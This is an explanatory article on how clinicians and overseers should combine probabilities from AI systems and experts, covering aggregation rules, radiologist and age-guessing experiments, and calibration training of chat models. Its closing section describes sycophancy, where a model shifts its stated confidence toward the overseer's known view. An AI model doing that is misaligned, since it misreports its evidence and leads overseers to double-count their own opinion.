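Suppose the AI's score is 60% and the specialist's estimate is 80%. The odds are 1.5 and 4, and their product is 6. Raising 6 to the power 0.585 gives odds of 2.85, or 74%. The multiplication rule uses a power of 1 and gives 86%, while geometric pooling uses a power of 0.5 and gives 71%.

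The clinician can't divide out the prior without knowing it, so the rule uses a power below 1 instead. If the signals bear directly on the outcome and are conditionally independent, the two reports should combine to 99% with a shared prior of 5%, 86% with a prior of 50%, and 60% with a prior of 80%. The rule's 74% is a compromise between these answers.

### The regret bounds

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) began this line of research with the problem of combining three forecasts of rain in Tel Aviv: 60%, 77% and 90%. In its model, the states are known because they are the two possible outcomes. If the signals are also conditionally independent, the clinician needs only the two reports and the prior, as in the marble game. The paper suggests guessing that the prior is the average of the reports. For reports of 60% and 80%, the clinician multiplies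 their odds to get 6, then divides by the odds of 70%, which gives a probability of 72%. This rule has a regret of 0.0260, compared with 0.0625 for simple averaging, and a small adjustment lowers it to 0.0250.

They also proved that no rule can guarantee less than about 0.0225. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, developed a way to compute rules that come close to this limit. Chen and colleagues get equally close with their formula by changing the power to 0.5168. The table shows how the limits depend on what the clinician knows:

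| What the clinician can assume | No rule can guarantee less than | Best regret achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionally independent signals, known states | 0.0225 | 0.0226 |
| Conditionally independent signals, unknown states | 0.0234 | 0.0255 |
| The same, but the clinician knows how often each source gives each report | 0.0225 | 0.0228 |
| One source has all the other's information, but the clinician doesn't know which | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
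| Nothing about how the signals are related | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Knowing how often a source gives each report reveals its average report, and therefore its prior. This lowers the regret to zero when the states are known and the signals are conditionally independent, but not when the states are unknown, because different pairs of risk groups can produce the same reports equally often.

In the worst case for the rule with a power of 0.585, the risk is 21% in the low-risk group and 100% in the high-risk group. Each source reports 21% only when its signal proves that the patient is low-risk. Otherwise it reports 87%, which leaves the patient's group uncertain. If one source reports 21% and the other 87%, the correct answer is 21%, but the rule gives 58%.

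No formula can avoid this kind of error, because the opposite situation is also possible. To prove the lower bound of 0.0234, Chen and colleagues use two situations in which each source reports either 1/6 or 5/6. In one, a report of 5/6 proves the patient is high-risk, so the correct answer to a split is 5/6. In the other, a report of 1/6 proves the patient is low-risk, so the correct answer is 1/6. If the two situations are equally likely, a clinician who sees a split can do no better than to answer 1/2.

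The last row of the table comes from an example by Arieli and colleagues. Each source sees the result of its own fair coin toss, and the event happens exactly when the two results differ. One result alone gives no information about the event, so both sources always report 50%, but the two results together determine whether it happens. No rule that uses only the reports can do better than answering 50%, and the regret is 0.25. A clinician who always answers 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25 in every situation, so ignoring both sources is an optimal rule for minimizing worst-case regret.

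More sources don't necessarily help either. Suppose 1,000 sources with conditionally independent signals assess one patient, and about 750 give a probability of 75% while the rest give 25%. If their shared prior is 50%, this pattern can mean that the event will almost certainly happen. If their prior is 70%, it can mean that the event almost certainly won't happen, because nearly all the sources would have given 75% if it were going to. Arieli and colleagues extend this example to show that as the number of sources grows, the lowest regret anyone can guarantee without knowing the prior approaches 0.25.

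### What a worst-case guarantee is worth

The guarantee is useful to a clinician who knows nothing about the prior. Someone who guesses a prior of 20% when it is really 80% will combine reports of 60% and 80% into 96%, although the correct answer is 60%. The robust rule gives 74%, which is much closer. Arieli and colleagues also point out that people often have to act the first time they encounter an expert, before they can learn the expert's track record.

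But even rough knowledge of the prior can be more useful than the guarantee. Suppose the clinician knows only that both sources have the same prior, somewhere between 20% and 40%, and that their signals are conditionally independent and bear directly on the outcome. Reports of 60% and 80% then combine to a probability between 90% and 96%. The rule's 74% is below that range because the rule also allows for priors the clinician has ruled out.

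The robust rule can even move a clinician's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a specialist at the community practice, where the base rate is 5%, gives a patient an 80% chance of having the condition. The software's score of 60% becomes 7% when corrected for the local base rate. Because 7% is above the base rate, it supports the diagnosis, and the specialist should raise the estimate to 86% if the evidence is conditionally independent. The robust rule treats 7% as strong evidence against the condition and combines it with the specialist's 80% to give 34%.

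The guarantee also depends on assumptions that may fail in a hospital. It requires reports that are calibrated for the patient's own population, so it doesn't cover the uncorrected score of 60%. It requires conditional independence, but a risk score and a specialist may use some of the same data, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. And squared error penalizes a missed emergency and a false alarm of the same size equally, which few clinicians would accept.

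Other methods use partial knowledge. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) assumes only that each source is calibrated and that the decision maker can see how often each combination of reports occurs. In its example, one forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain on the first two-thirds of days and 2/3 on the rest. Another gives 2/3 on the first third of days and 1/3 on the rest. Since the second forecaster is calibrated, it must rain on two-thirds of the days in the first third of the period. That is all the rain the first forecaster's 1/3 allows for the first two-thirds of the period, so the middle third must be dry. When both forecasters give 1/3, the chance of rain is zero, although any average of their reports would be 1/3. Calibration rarely determines the answer so completely, but the best guaranteed result is always at least as good as following the best single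 source.

A hospital with detailed records can do more. In *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, Tang and Zhang (2026) consider a hospital that knows how common each type of patient is and what each source reports for each type, but not the true risks. Suppose three types are equally common. One source gives 30% for types A and B and 70% for type C, while another gives 10% for type A and 60% for types B and C. If both are calibrated, the risk for type B must be 50%. Tang and Zhang show how to use such records to build a new source that remains calibrated, whereas a rule designed for the worst case may not be. But their efficient method sometimes has to randomise, so two patients of the same type could get different scores.

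A clinician who can question the sources may not need a worst-case rule. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every expert sees one shared signal and one private signal, and the quantity to be estimated is the sum of all the signals. The experts' estimates alone don't show how much information they share. But if one expert also predicts another's estimate, the best prediction is the shared signal, and subtracting it from each estimate reveals the private ones. The clinician could ask the specialist what score they expect from the software. The clinician could also ask each source what probability it would have given before seeing the patient. If the sources share a prior, and their signals are conditionally independent and bear directly on the outcome, the answer to that second question is enough to reduce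 the regret to zero.

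## Radiologists and age-guessers given AI advice

Few people work out likelihood ratios when an AI system gives them advice. Two large experiments measured what they do instead. In the first, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023 and last revised in August 2026).

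The 227 radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results, none of which the AI used. For each patient, the radiologists gave a probability for each possible finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

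The cases came from the records of 324 patients at Stanford. Most of the findings have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to read every case. A finding counted as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50%, so accuracy in this experiment means agreement with the panel.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions. To measure how an AI's number changes someone's judgment, researchers need the same person's reading of the same case with and without it, and the other two groups provided this. In one, 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to let them forget the cases. The remaining 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then with it.

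The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI, a 2019 image classifier called CheXpert, was accurate enough to help. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it gave the higher number to the patient with the finding 85% of the time, which beat 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its number with a radiologist's would have reached 88%. However, the AI's ranking depends on using the panel as the standard, and when measured against the average reading of the other participants, it beat only 43% of the radiologists.

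When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but their accuracy did not change significantly. With only the X-ray, their probabilities were on average 22.6 points from the panel's verdict. Adding the clinical history brought them 0.9 points closer.

The AI's advice had little effect on average accuracy because gains and losses cancelled out. Accuracy improved when the AI's stated probability was below 20% and fell when it was in the middle of the range. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that a finding was absent less accurate. Extra information can't make a correct Bayesian less accurate on average in any of these groups, so the radiologists must have been making a systematic error.

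### Too little weight and ignored overlap

Agarwal and colleagues consider two possible errors. Radiologists might give the AI's number too little weight compared with their own reading. They might also treat it as independent of what they had already seen, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. With *O* for odds, the model of updating is

$$O(\text{with AI})=L^{\,b}\times O(\text{without AI})^{\,d}$$

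Here *L* is the likelihood ratio of the AI's number, *b* is the weight on the AI, and *d* is the weight on the radiologist's own reading. Easwaran and colleagues also used exponents to strengthen or weaken a source. A correct Bayesian sets both weights to 1 and calculates *L* given what they have already seen in the X-ray. Someone who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own uses the *L* that would be right for a person who had not seen the X-ray.

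To estimate the correct *L* for each case, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's numbers and the radiologist's unaided ones. They then tested which version of the equation best matched how the radiologists had updated. The version that ignores the overlap fit clearly better than the others, with *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88.

An example shows what these weights do. Suppose a calibrated AI works in a population where 15% of patients have a finding, close to the rate in the experiment, and a radiologist is at 20% after reading the X-ray. The correct likelihood ratios in the third column are invented for illustration:

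| AI's probability | Likelihood ratio if independent | Correct likelihood ratio, given the radiologist's reading | Correct new probability | New probability with the estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7% | 18% |
| 30% | 2.4 | 0.5 | 11% | 27% |
| 60% | 8.5 | 2 | 33% | 34% |

When the AI gives 5%, it has independent evidence that the patient is healthy, but the radiologist hardly lowers their estimate. A report of 30% should also lower it, because the radiologist has already seen the faint shadow behind the report, and the AI usually gives a higher number when such a shadow is disease. The radiologist instead raises their estimate, since 30% is twice the base rate. At 60% the two errors happen to cancel. Ignoring the overlap makes the evidence look about four times too strong, and giving it too little weight brings it back to roughly the right strength.

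Agarwal and colleagues sorted the real readings by what ignoring the overlap would do to the update. The table gives the change in distance from the panel's verdict, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements. The bottom row weights each group by its share of readings:

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed | Correct updating | Too little weight only | Both errors |
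|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence points the right way and looks no stronger than it is | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
| Evidence points the right way but looks too strong | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Evidence points the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 | −6.0 | +2.3 |
| All readings | 100% | +0.2 | −7.7 | −5.4 | +0.1 |

Correct updating would have removed about a third of the radiologists' distance from the panel. When the model assumes their only error is giving the AI too little weight (0.53), they keep most of this gain. Someone who moves too little still moves in the right direction, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that this error alone can never make a decision worse if the person weights their own reading correctly. The gain disappears only when radiologists also ignore the overlap. The model with both errors predicts the direction of the changes correctly in every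 group but understates their size, so it can't fully explain what the radiologists did.

Results also varied by radiologist, and 48% did improve on average with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who benefits. Radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

### Advice without a number

In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, 377 US residents each looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. After each answer, they read a message from an "AI Assistant" stating whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and they could revise their answer. Unlike the radiologists, they received no probability from the AI, so they had no reported odds from which to work out the strength of the evidence.

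The AI was correct on 76% of the photographs. Participants' probabilities were on the correct side of 50% in 62% of cases before the advice and 66% after it. They left their probability unchanged in 79% of cases.

In the 60,252 pairs of answers, participants who were already confident barely moved when the AI agreed with them. Those who put the probability that someone was over 21 at 90% or above moved by less than one point on average when the AI said "over 21". Confident participants moved much further when the AI disagreed. Those at 10% or below went from an average of 2.5% to 32% when the AI said "over 21", and those at 90% or above fell from 98% to 78% when it said "under 21". Participants who leaned only slightly against the AI's answer moved by about 8 points.

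Bayes' theorem predicts nearly the reverse. If the advice is independent of what the participant saw, "over 21" has the likelihood ratio of 2.75 calculated earlier. That should move a participant who starts at 2.5% to only 7%, but one who starts at 45% to 69%.

Half the participants could have done this calculation because the researchers told them how often the AI was right for people over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%) and repeated these rates with every recommendation. The other half learned nothing about the AI's accuracy. The two groups updated in almost the same way and were about equally accurate.

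One reason may be that the uninformed group had already guessed well. They put the AI's overall accuracy at 67% on average, and the informed group, who had read that it was 76%, put it at 68%. Both groups underrated the "under 21" recommendations most. These were right 80% of the time, but the informed group's average estimate was 62%. Some of that group may have confused the 80% with the 70% they had read, which is the share of people under 21 whom the AI identified correctly. Murphy and Winkler distinguished these two ways of reading a track record.

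Kovach and colleagues compared three rules as descriptions of what participants did:

- The quasi-Bayesian rule is the equation for the radiologists with an added bias towards one answer. It ignores any overlap between the advice and what the participant saw.
- The contraction rule moves everyone a fixed share of the way towards a fixed probability for each message. For "over 21", the best fit is 30% of the way towards 85%.
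- The inertial rule leaves people where they are if their probability already fits the advice. Otherwise, it moves them part of the way to the nearest probability that does.

"More likely over 21" fits any probability of at least 50%. In a more flexible version of the inertial rule, people can read the message as a stronger claim, and the best-fitting threshold is 68%. Using the published estimates, the rules give roughly these answers after the AI says "over 21":

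| | From 2.5% | From 45% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32% | 53% | 95% |
| Bayes' theorem, if independent | 7% | 69% | 98% |
| Quasi-Bayesian rule | 10% | 62% | 95% |
| Contraction rule | 27% | 57% | 92% |
| Inertial rule, threshold of 50% | 29% | 48% | 95% |
| Inertial rule, threshold of 68% | 29% | 54% | 95% |

Under the contraction rule, a very confident person becomes less confident when the AI agrees with them, but participants on average did not. The quasi-Bayesian rule hardly moves people who start near 0% or 100%. On answers held back from the fitting, its average squared error was 0.0402. The error was 0.0336 for both the contraction rule and the simple inertial rule, and 0.0330 for the flexible inertial rule. The simple inertial rule reaches 0.0336 with only one adjustable number.

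The ranking of the rules stayed the same when Kovach and colleagues allowed for the possibility that people who put a slider at 0% don't mean they are certain, as a defender of the quasi-Bayesian rule might argue. But no rule describes everyone, and the quasi-Bayesian rule predicted better than the flexible inertial rule for 38% of participants. When Kovach and colleagues re-examined the radiologists' data, they found suggestive signs of the same pattern in cases where the AI's prediction had been fairly certain.

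### Inertial updating

Two of the experiment's three authors had helped to develop the inertial rule, so they were partly testing their own theory. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) presents the rule as one for people who understand what a source has told them but have no idea how the source arrived at it. Such people can't say how probable the message would be if the claim were true or if it were false, so they have no likelihood ratio.

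People given AI advice could invent their own probabilities for each message in each state of the world, but Dominiak and colleagues prove that this gives no guidance, because almost any way of updating can then be presented as Bayesian. The main requirement, which Genest and Schervish found, is that the prior is an average of the possible posteriors. People can meet it just by responding to plain facts in the right direction.

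In inertial updating, the person instead treats the message as a limit on which probabilities are acceptable, and picks the acceptable ones closest to their prior. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 50% chance of no improvement, 30% of partial improvement and 20% of complete improvement. An AI then reports that 80% of similar patients improved at least partly. The doctor has to raise the total for the two kinds of improvement from 50% to 80%. If they keep the two in their old proportions, they end up with 20% for no improvement, 48% for partial and 32% for complete.

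This is Jeffrey's rule, on which Roussos built his alternative to supra-Bayesian updating. It follows from a large family of distance measures, including the most common ones in information theory. With ordinary geometric distance, the doctor would instead add 15 percentage points to each kind of improvement and end at 20%, 45% and 35%. For vaguer messages, such as "complete improvement is at least twice as likely as partial", even measures within that family can give different answers. Two people with the same prior and message may then reach different conclusions, and they can't tell from the message who is right.

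The basic rule assumes full trust in the source. For sources that deserve only partial trust, Dominiak and colleagues add a weight *w* on the prior:

$$\text{new probability}=w\times\text{prior}+(1-w)\times\text{nearest acceptable probability}$$

The simple inertial rule in the age-guessing experiment has this form, with *w* estimated at 0.44. An overseer who updated this way and initially thought a delivery was 20% likely to be late would move to 37% if the system said only that it was more likely than not to be late.

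If the system reports exactly 60%, only one probability is acceptable. Inertial updating then becomes a weighted average of the prior and the report, as Kovach and colleagues note, which here gives 42%. With full trust, it becomes deference to the report. So an overseer with a numerical report gets from inertial updating only the formulas that proved inadequate in the first case.

The inertial rule is also a poor standard for verbal advice when the overseer knows anything about the source. A person who is 60% sure that someone is over 21 and hears the AI agree should move to 80% if the advice is independent. With a threshold of 50%, the rule leaves them at 60%, so agreement never counts as evidence, however reliable the source is. The rule seems better suited to describing how people respond to a source they can't judge than to guiding those who can judge it.

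### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

The age-guessers never found out whether the AI had been right. People who get feedback can quickly learn to correct an AI's numbers. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

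The AI was right half the time, but its stated confidence meant something different for each of four groups of participants. For one group the AI was overconfident, and a stated 75% meant a 50% chance of being right. For another it was underconfident, and a stated 25% meant a 50% chance. For the third group, a stated 50% meant a 50% chance. For the fourth, higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong.

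| AI's confidence | Participants correct in trials 1–10 | Participants correct in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

An ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time. In the reversed group, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of those who failed had stopped using the AI's confidence altogether, which did them no harm.

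Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation in which people raise the AI's stated odds to a power and multiply the result by a constant that represents general trust. The exponent and the constant change after every trial, and they change more when the outcome is further from what the person expected. The estimates imply that participants with the overconfident AI initially treated a stated confidence of about 25% as even odds. After 50 trials, that figure had risen to about 66%, most of the way to the correct 75%.

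This is encouraging for an overseer whose system's probabilities are consistently too high or too low. But the conditions made learning easy, because participants saw the answer after every trial and the signal was very informative. More importantly, participants had no evidence of their own, so they learned how to read the AI's number but could not learn how much it overlapped with what they already knew. Misjudging that overlap was the more serious of the radiologists' errors.

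People are slower to change their view of how accurate an AI is overall. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel plans and questions about images. Its accuracy differed by task. Participants revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayes' theorem requires.

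Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it get 7 out of 10 answers right. The AI then gets 5 of the next 10 right. The combined record is 12 out of 20, so the person should now expect 60%. If they update at half the rate, they expect 65%.

Participants also partly carried their estimates from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would reset their beliefs between tasks. That seems too strict, since a system that is bad at one task may well be worse at others too. But an overseer who revises slowly will keep using an outdated likelihood ratio long after a developer replaces the model.

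### Coarser signals and separate roles

If people misuse an AI's probabilities, a designer could give them less detailed advice. Kovach and colleagues cite *Calibrated Coarsening* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025), which shows that a coarse verbal recommendation is the best form of advice for people who update with a bias. The designer can choose the categories so that these people's responses are closer to the right answer. Someone who updates correctly can't benefit from this, because a category such as "likely" contains less information than a number.

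Seeing the AI's number improved radiologists' accuracy when the number was below 20% and reduced their accuracy when it was in the middle of the range. These results suggest that a system could report that a finding is unlikely when its number is low and otherwise show nothing. The benefit would depend on how radiologists interpreted the absence of a report. Those who knew the rule could infer that the number was not low, and might treat that as evidence too.

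Coarse advice raised the age-guessers' accuracy by only 4 points, while following the AI every time would have raised it by about 14. No group in the experiment received the AI's actual probabilities, so the results can't show whether probabilities would have helped more or less than coarse advice.

The other remedy is to stop combining the two opinions. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate, from the AI's probability for each case, whether the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who has seen that probability should decide it. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing, and they varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

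Seeing the AI's probability helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but in those cases the AI alone was more accurate than a radiologist who had seen its probability. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without its probability. Seeing the probability didn't make them faster either. So radiologists with AI assistance were rarely the best choice. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability. If radiologists updated correctly on that probability, they should see it in every case they decide.

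Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued more generally for separating the roles of AI and radiologists. An overseer who divides cases this way either defers to the system or ignores it, depending on how confident it is. This gives up any benefit of combining their judgments, but the radiologists in this experiment weren't getting that benefit anyway.

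The evidence for this division is a calculation from the experiment's data, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test the division in practice. The calculation considers one finding at a time, but a real X-ray can show several, and the AI's predictions may be confident for some and uncertain for others. Radiologists might also behave differently if they received only the cases with uncertain predictions. Knowing that the prediction was uncertain gives them information about the patient, which they could misuse as they misused the AI's stated probability. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether training could correct the radiologists' errors, which would make the division unnecessary.

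## A chat model asked how sure it is

The AI that advised the radiologists was a classifier, a program that outputs only a set of probabilities. A chat model produces text, so if someone asks how sure it is, it writes a percentage the same way it writes everything else. Researchers call that percentage verbalised confidence.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A model that states "60%" might therefore have stated "70%" on another draw. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) lists two other ways to measure a model's confidence: the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer, and how well its answers agree when someone asks the same question repeatedly.

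A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can differ widely in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the token probabilities were higher for the right answer about 80% of the time, while the stated confidence was higher for it only 61% of the time. But token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write that text, and a model can be almost certain to write a wrong answer.

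Most of these studies ask a model how sure it is that its own answer is right. For a yes-or-no claim, this confidence can be converted into a probability that the claim is true. If the claim is that a delivery will be late, 60% confidence in the answer "late" means a probability of 60%, and 60% confidence in "on time" means 40%.

### How training shapes the number

Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, mostly in maths and programming. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p*, whatever confidence the model states. This reward doesn't discourage a model from stating 99% confidence in answers that are right 40% of the time.

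In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, this training raised the model's average confidence from about 88% to more than 98% on problems from a hard US maths competition, although the model solved only about four in ten of them. They argue that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one right response to each training problem. The near-certainty then carries over to new problems, where the model's response may be wrong.

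Over all five sets of problems, accuracy rose by 11 points, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank by only 7, from 44 points to 37. Stated confidence also became less informative, ranking a right answer above a wrong one just 53% of the time. When Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on similar problems in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, that figure rose from 64% to 78%, so correctness-only training doesn't always make stated confidence less informative. But even in their experiment, the trained model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 20 points.

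Developers can add a penalty for miscalibration to the reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the version used by a method called RLCR. With *c* for the stated confidence and *z* for the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong),

$$\text{reward}=z-(c-z)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. To see what it does, take the average over the two outcomes:

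$$E[\text{reward}]=p-\left[p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2\right]=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when *c* equals *p*, so the model's average score is highest when it states the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 60%, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average and stating 100% scores 0.20. Scoring rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. A model that states *p* scores *p*² on average, which rises with *p*, so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

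The penalty works reasonably well. It cut the average gap from 37 points to 14 in tests by Ma and colleagues, and from 32 to 16 when Lee and Lee trained the same model on other maths problems.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

The derivation suggests that a model can be both accurate and calibrated, but Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict during training, which changes a model in many small steps. Suppose the model is overconfident, and its confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A step that makes right answers more likely will then also raise its confidence, which was already too high, while a step that lowers its confidence will make right answers less likely. They prove that under these conditions the best step for accuracy and the best step for calibration point in conflicting directions.

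In their experiment, adding the Brier penalty cut accuracy on the hard competition problems from 40.0% to 32.8%. Their own method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, so each reward changes only its own part of the text. Across the five sets, it reached 60.8% accuracy with a gap of 13 points, compared with 56.5% and 14 points for the combined reward.

Fan and colleagues report that calibration can even improve accuracy. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens and uses their relative probability as the confidence, instead of having the model write a number. This lets the penalty adjust the confidence directly. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose outcome was far from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes. In one training run, it reached 75.3% accuracy on maths with a gap of 9 points, while correctness-only training averaged 70.6% with a gap of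 20 points. Without the extra weight on those responses, CREDO's accuracy fell to 72.1%.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the proof concerns the direction of a single training step for a model that is already overconfident, while the derivation concerns the best end point for training. The loss of accuracy also varies a lot between models. Lee and Lee found that the Brier penalty lowered maths accuracy by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for an older Qwen model and 7.4 for a Llama model. On questions unlike the training problems, the penalty left two of the three more accurate than correctness-only training did. The conflict seems to come from particular training methods, and good ones mostly avoid it. But all these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor guide to the leading chat models.

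### Confidence that clusters on a few values

Wang and colleagues sampled maths answers from three open models as released. Stated confidence was below 50% in fewer than 5% of the responses, and it was high for wrong answers too. Training with the Brier penalty reduced the calibration error but didn't spread out the confidence values. After training, one model's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, although its success rate was 39.1% lower.

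A model learns only from the numbers it writes during training. Wang and colleagues prove that the pressure to write a given number more or less often is at most proportional to how often the model already writes it. A model that nearly always states 95% rarely writes 40%, so it rarely gets feedback that 40% would have scored better. They found that first training the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence reduced calibration errors for all five training methods they tried.

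An overseer who wants to act only on answers above some level of confidence has few levels to choose from. Fan and colleagues counted 10 to 22 usable thresholds for models trained to state calibrated confidence, compared with 372 on maths and 932 on programming for CREDO. They also found that a model's single stated number discards information. When they averaged all the numbers each model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, the averages separated right answers from wrong ones better than the written numbers did. An overseer can approximate this by asking the same question several times in fresh conversations and averaging the stated numbers.

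Clustering also affects how much evidence a stated probability provides. Suppose a model states 90% or more for nearly every answer, but states 60% for 5% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. A stated 60% has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, so an overseer who was 70% sure of the answer before seeing the model's confidence should drop to 37%.

### Whether there is a prior to divide out

Dividing out a system's prior assumes that it has one. Filbry and colleagues tested this by asking three models for the probabilities of future events and checking the answers against three rules. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%. A claim can't be more probable than another claim that it implies. Two wordings of the same claim must get the same probability. Anyone who breaks these rules is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair at the stated probabilities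 but together lose money whatever happens.

When each question came in a separate conversation, nearly every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. It gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures". When the related questions came in one conversation, Gemini broke the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4, a newer open model, broke them in one.

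The test counts any deviation, however small, and models that draw their numbers at random will always deviate a little, but the deviations in the examples are too large for that to be the whole explanation. Coherence within a conversation is a fairly easy test, because a model that has just written 35% only has to subtract it from 100%. Passing shows that the model can apply the rules of probability, but not that it would have given 35% in another conversation.

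Suppose a model reports 60% and gives its prior as either 3% or 10%, depending on how the overseer words the question. The likelihood ratio is then 48.5 or 13.5, and an overseer whose own prior is 20% ends at 92% or 77%. Asking in several wordings at least shows how much the answers vary. The overseer could also ask for the prior, supply the evidence and ask again, all in one conversation.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models update correctly when they have all the necessary numbers. The models had to identify a fictional protein from laboratory results. The prompt gave the prior and the probability distributions of results for each protein. In one example, the correct probability for a protein was 96.7%. Gemma 4 answered 64.3% when it had to reply at once and 96.7% when it could reason first. By the end of a series of experiments, the models that replied at once gave the true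 protein a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian's.

A harder version had no exact formula and needed a simulation. Gemini identified this, but without a way to run code, it described a simulation it had never run and gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. With code execution, it gave 27%.

More recent models may need less help. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt included all the relevant probabilities. The published figures imply that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right posteriors when the reports were independent.

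The prompts in these tests supplied the likelihoods, so the tests measured calculation more than judgement. An overseer's model has to estimate for itself how much more often port strikes precede late deliveries than punctual ones. *BASIL* comes closer to that situation because it asked six small or older models for the likelihoods as well as a prior and a posterior, on everyday questions such as how a negotiation would end. The stated posteriors were typically 20 to 45 points away from the ones implied by the models' own priors and likelihoods.

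The 2025 study by Imran and colleagues measured the probabilities that base models assign to text, instead of asking the models to state numbers. Base models have learned to predict text but have not been trained as chat assistants. In one example, a speaker says that they like "social observers", and the researchers measured how this changed the probability that the model would name Jane Austen instead of Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite author. They compared this change with the one that Bayes' theorem required, given the model's own likelihoods. The correlation between the two was 0.48 to 0.74 and was generally higher in larger models. On a logarithmic scale, however, the models' probabilities moved only 30% to 48% as far as they should have.

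An overseer could try to correct for this with an exponent, as Easwaran and colleagues do, but the result would be unreliable. If a model moves 40% as far as it should and its odds rise by a factor of 13.5, the correction gives a likelihood ratio of about 670. However, errors in measuring the likelihoods make updates look too small, and a base model's token probabilities are not the percentages a chat model writes. The models in *BASIL* also moved too far in some cases and not far enough in others, so no single exponent would have corrected them.

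### When the model has heard the overseer's view

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. It is separate from deliberate misreporting, but it is enough to spoil an overseer's update. Suppose an overseer tells a model they are 70% sure that a delivery will be late. The model has no evidence of its own and would otherwise have stated 50%, but it now states 60%. An overseer who treats this report as independent evidence from a source that started at 50% moves from 70% to 78%. They have counted their own opinion twice and gained no evidence about the delivery.

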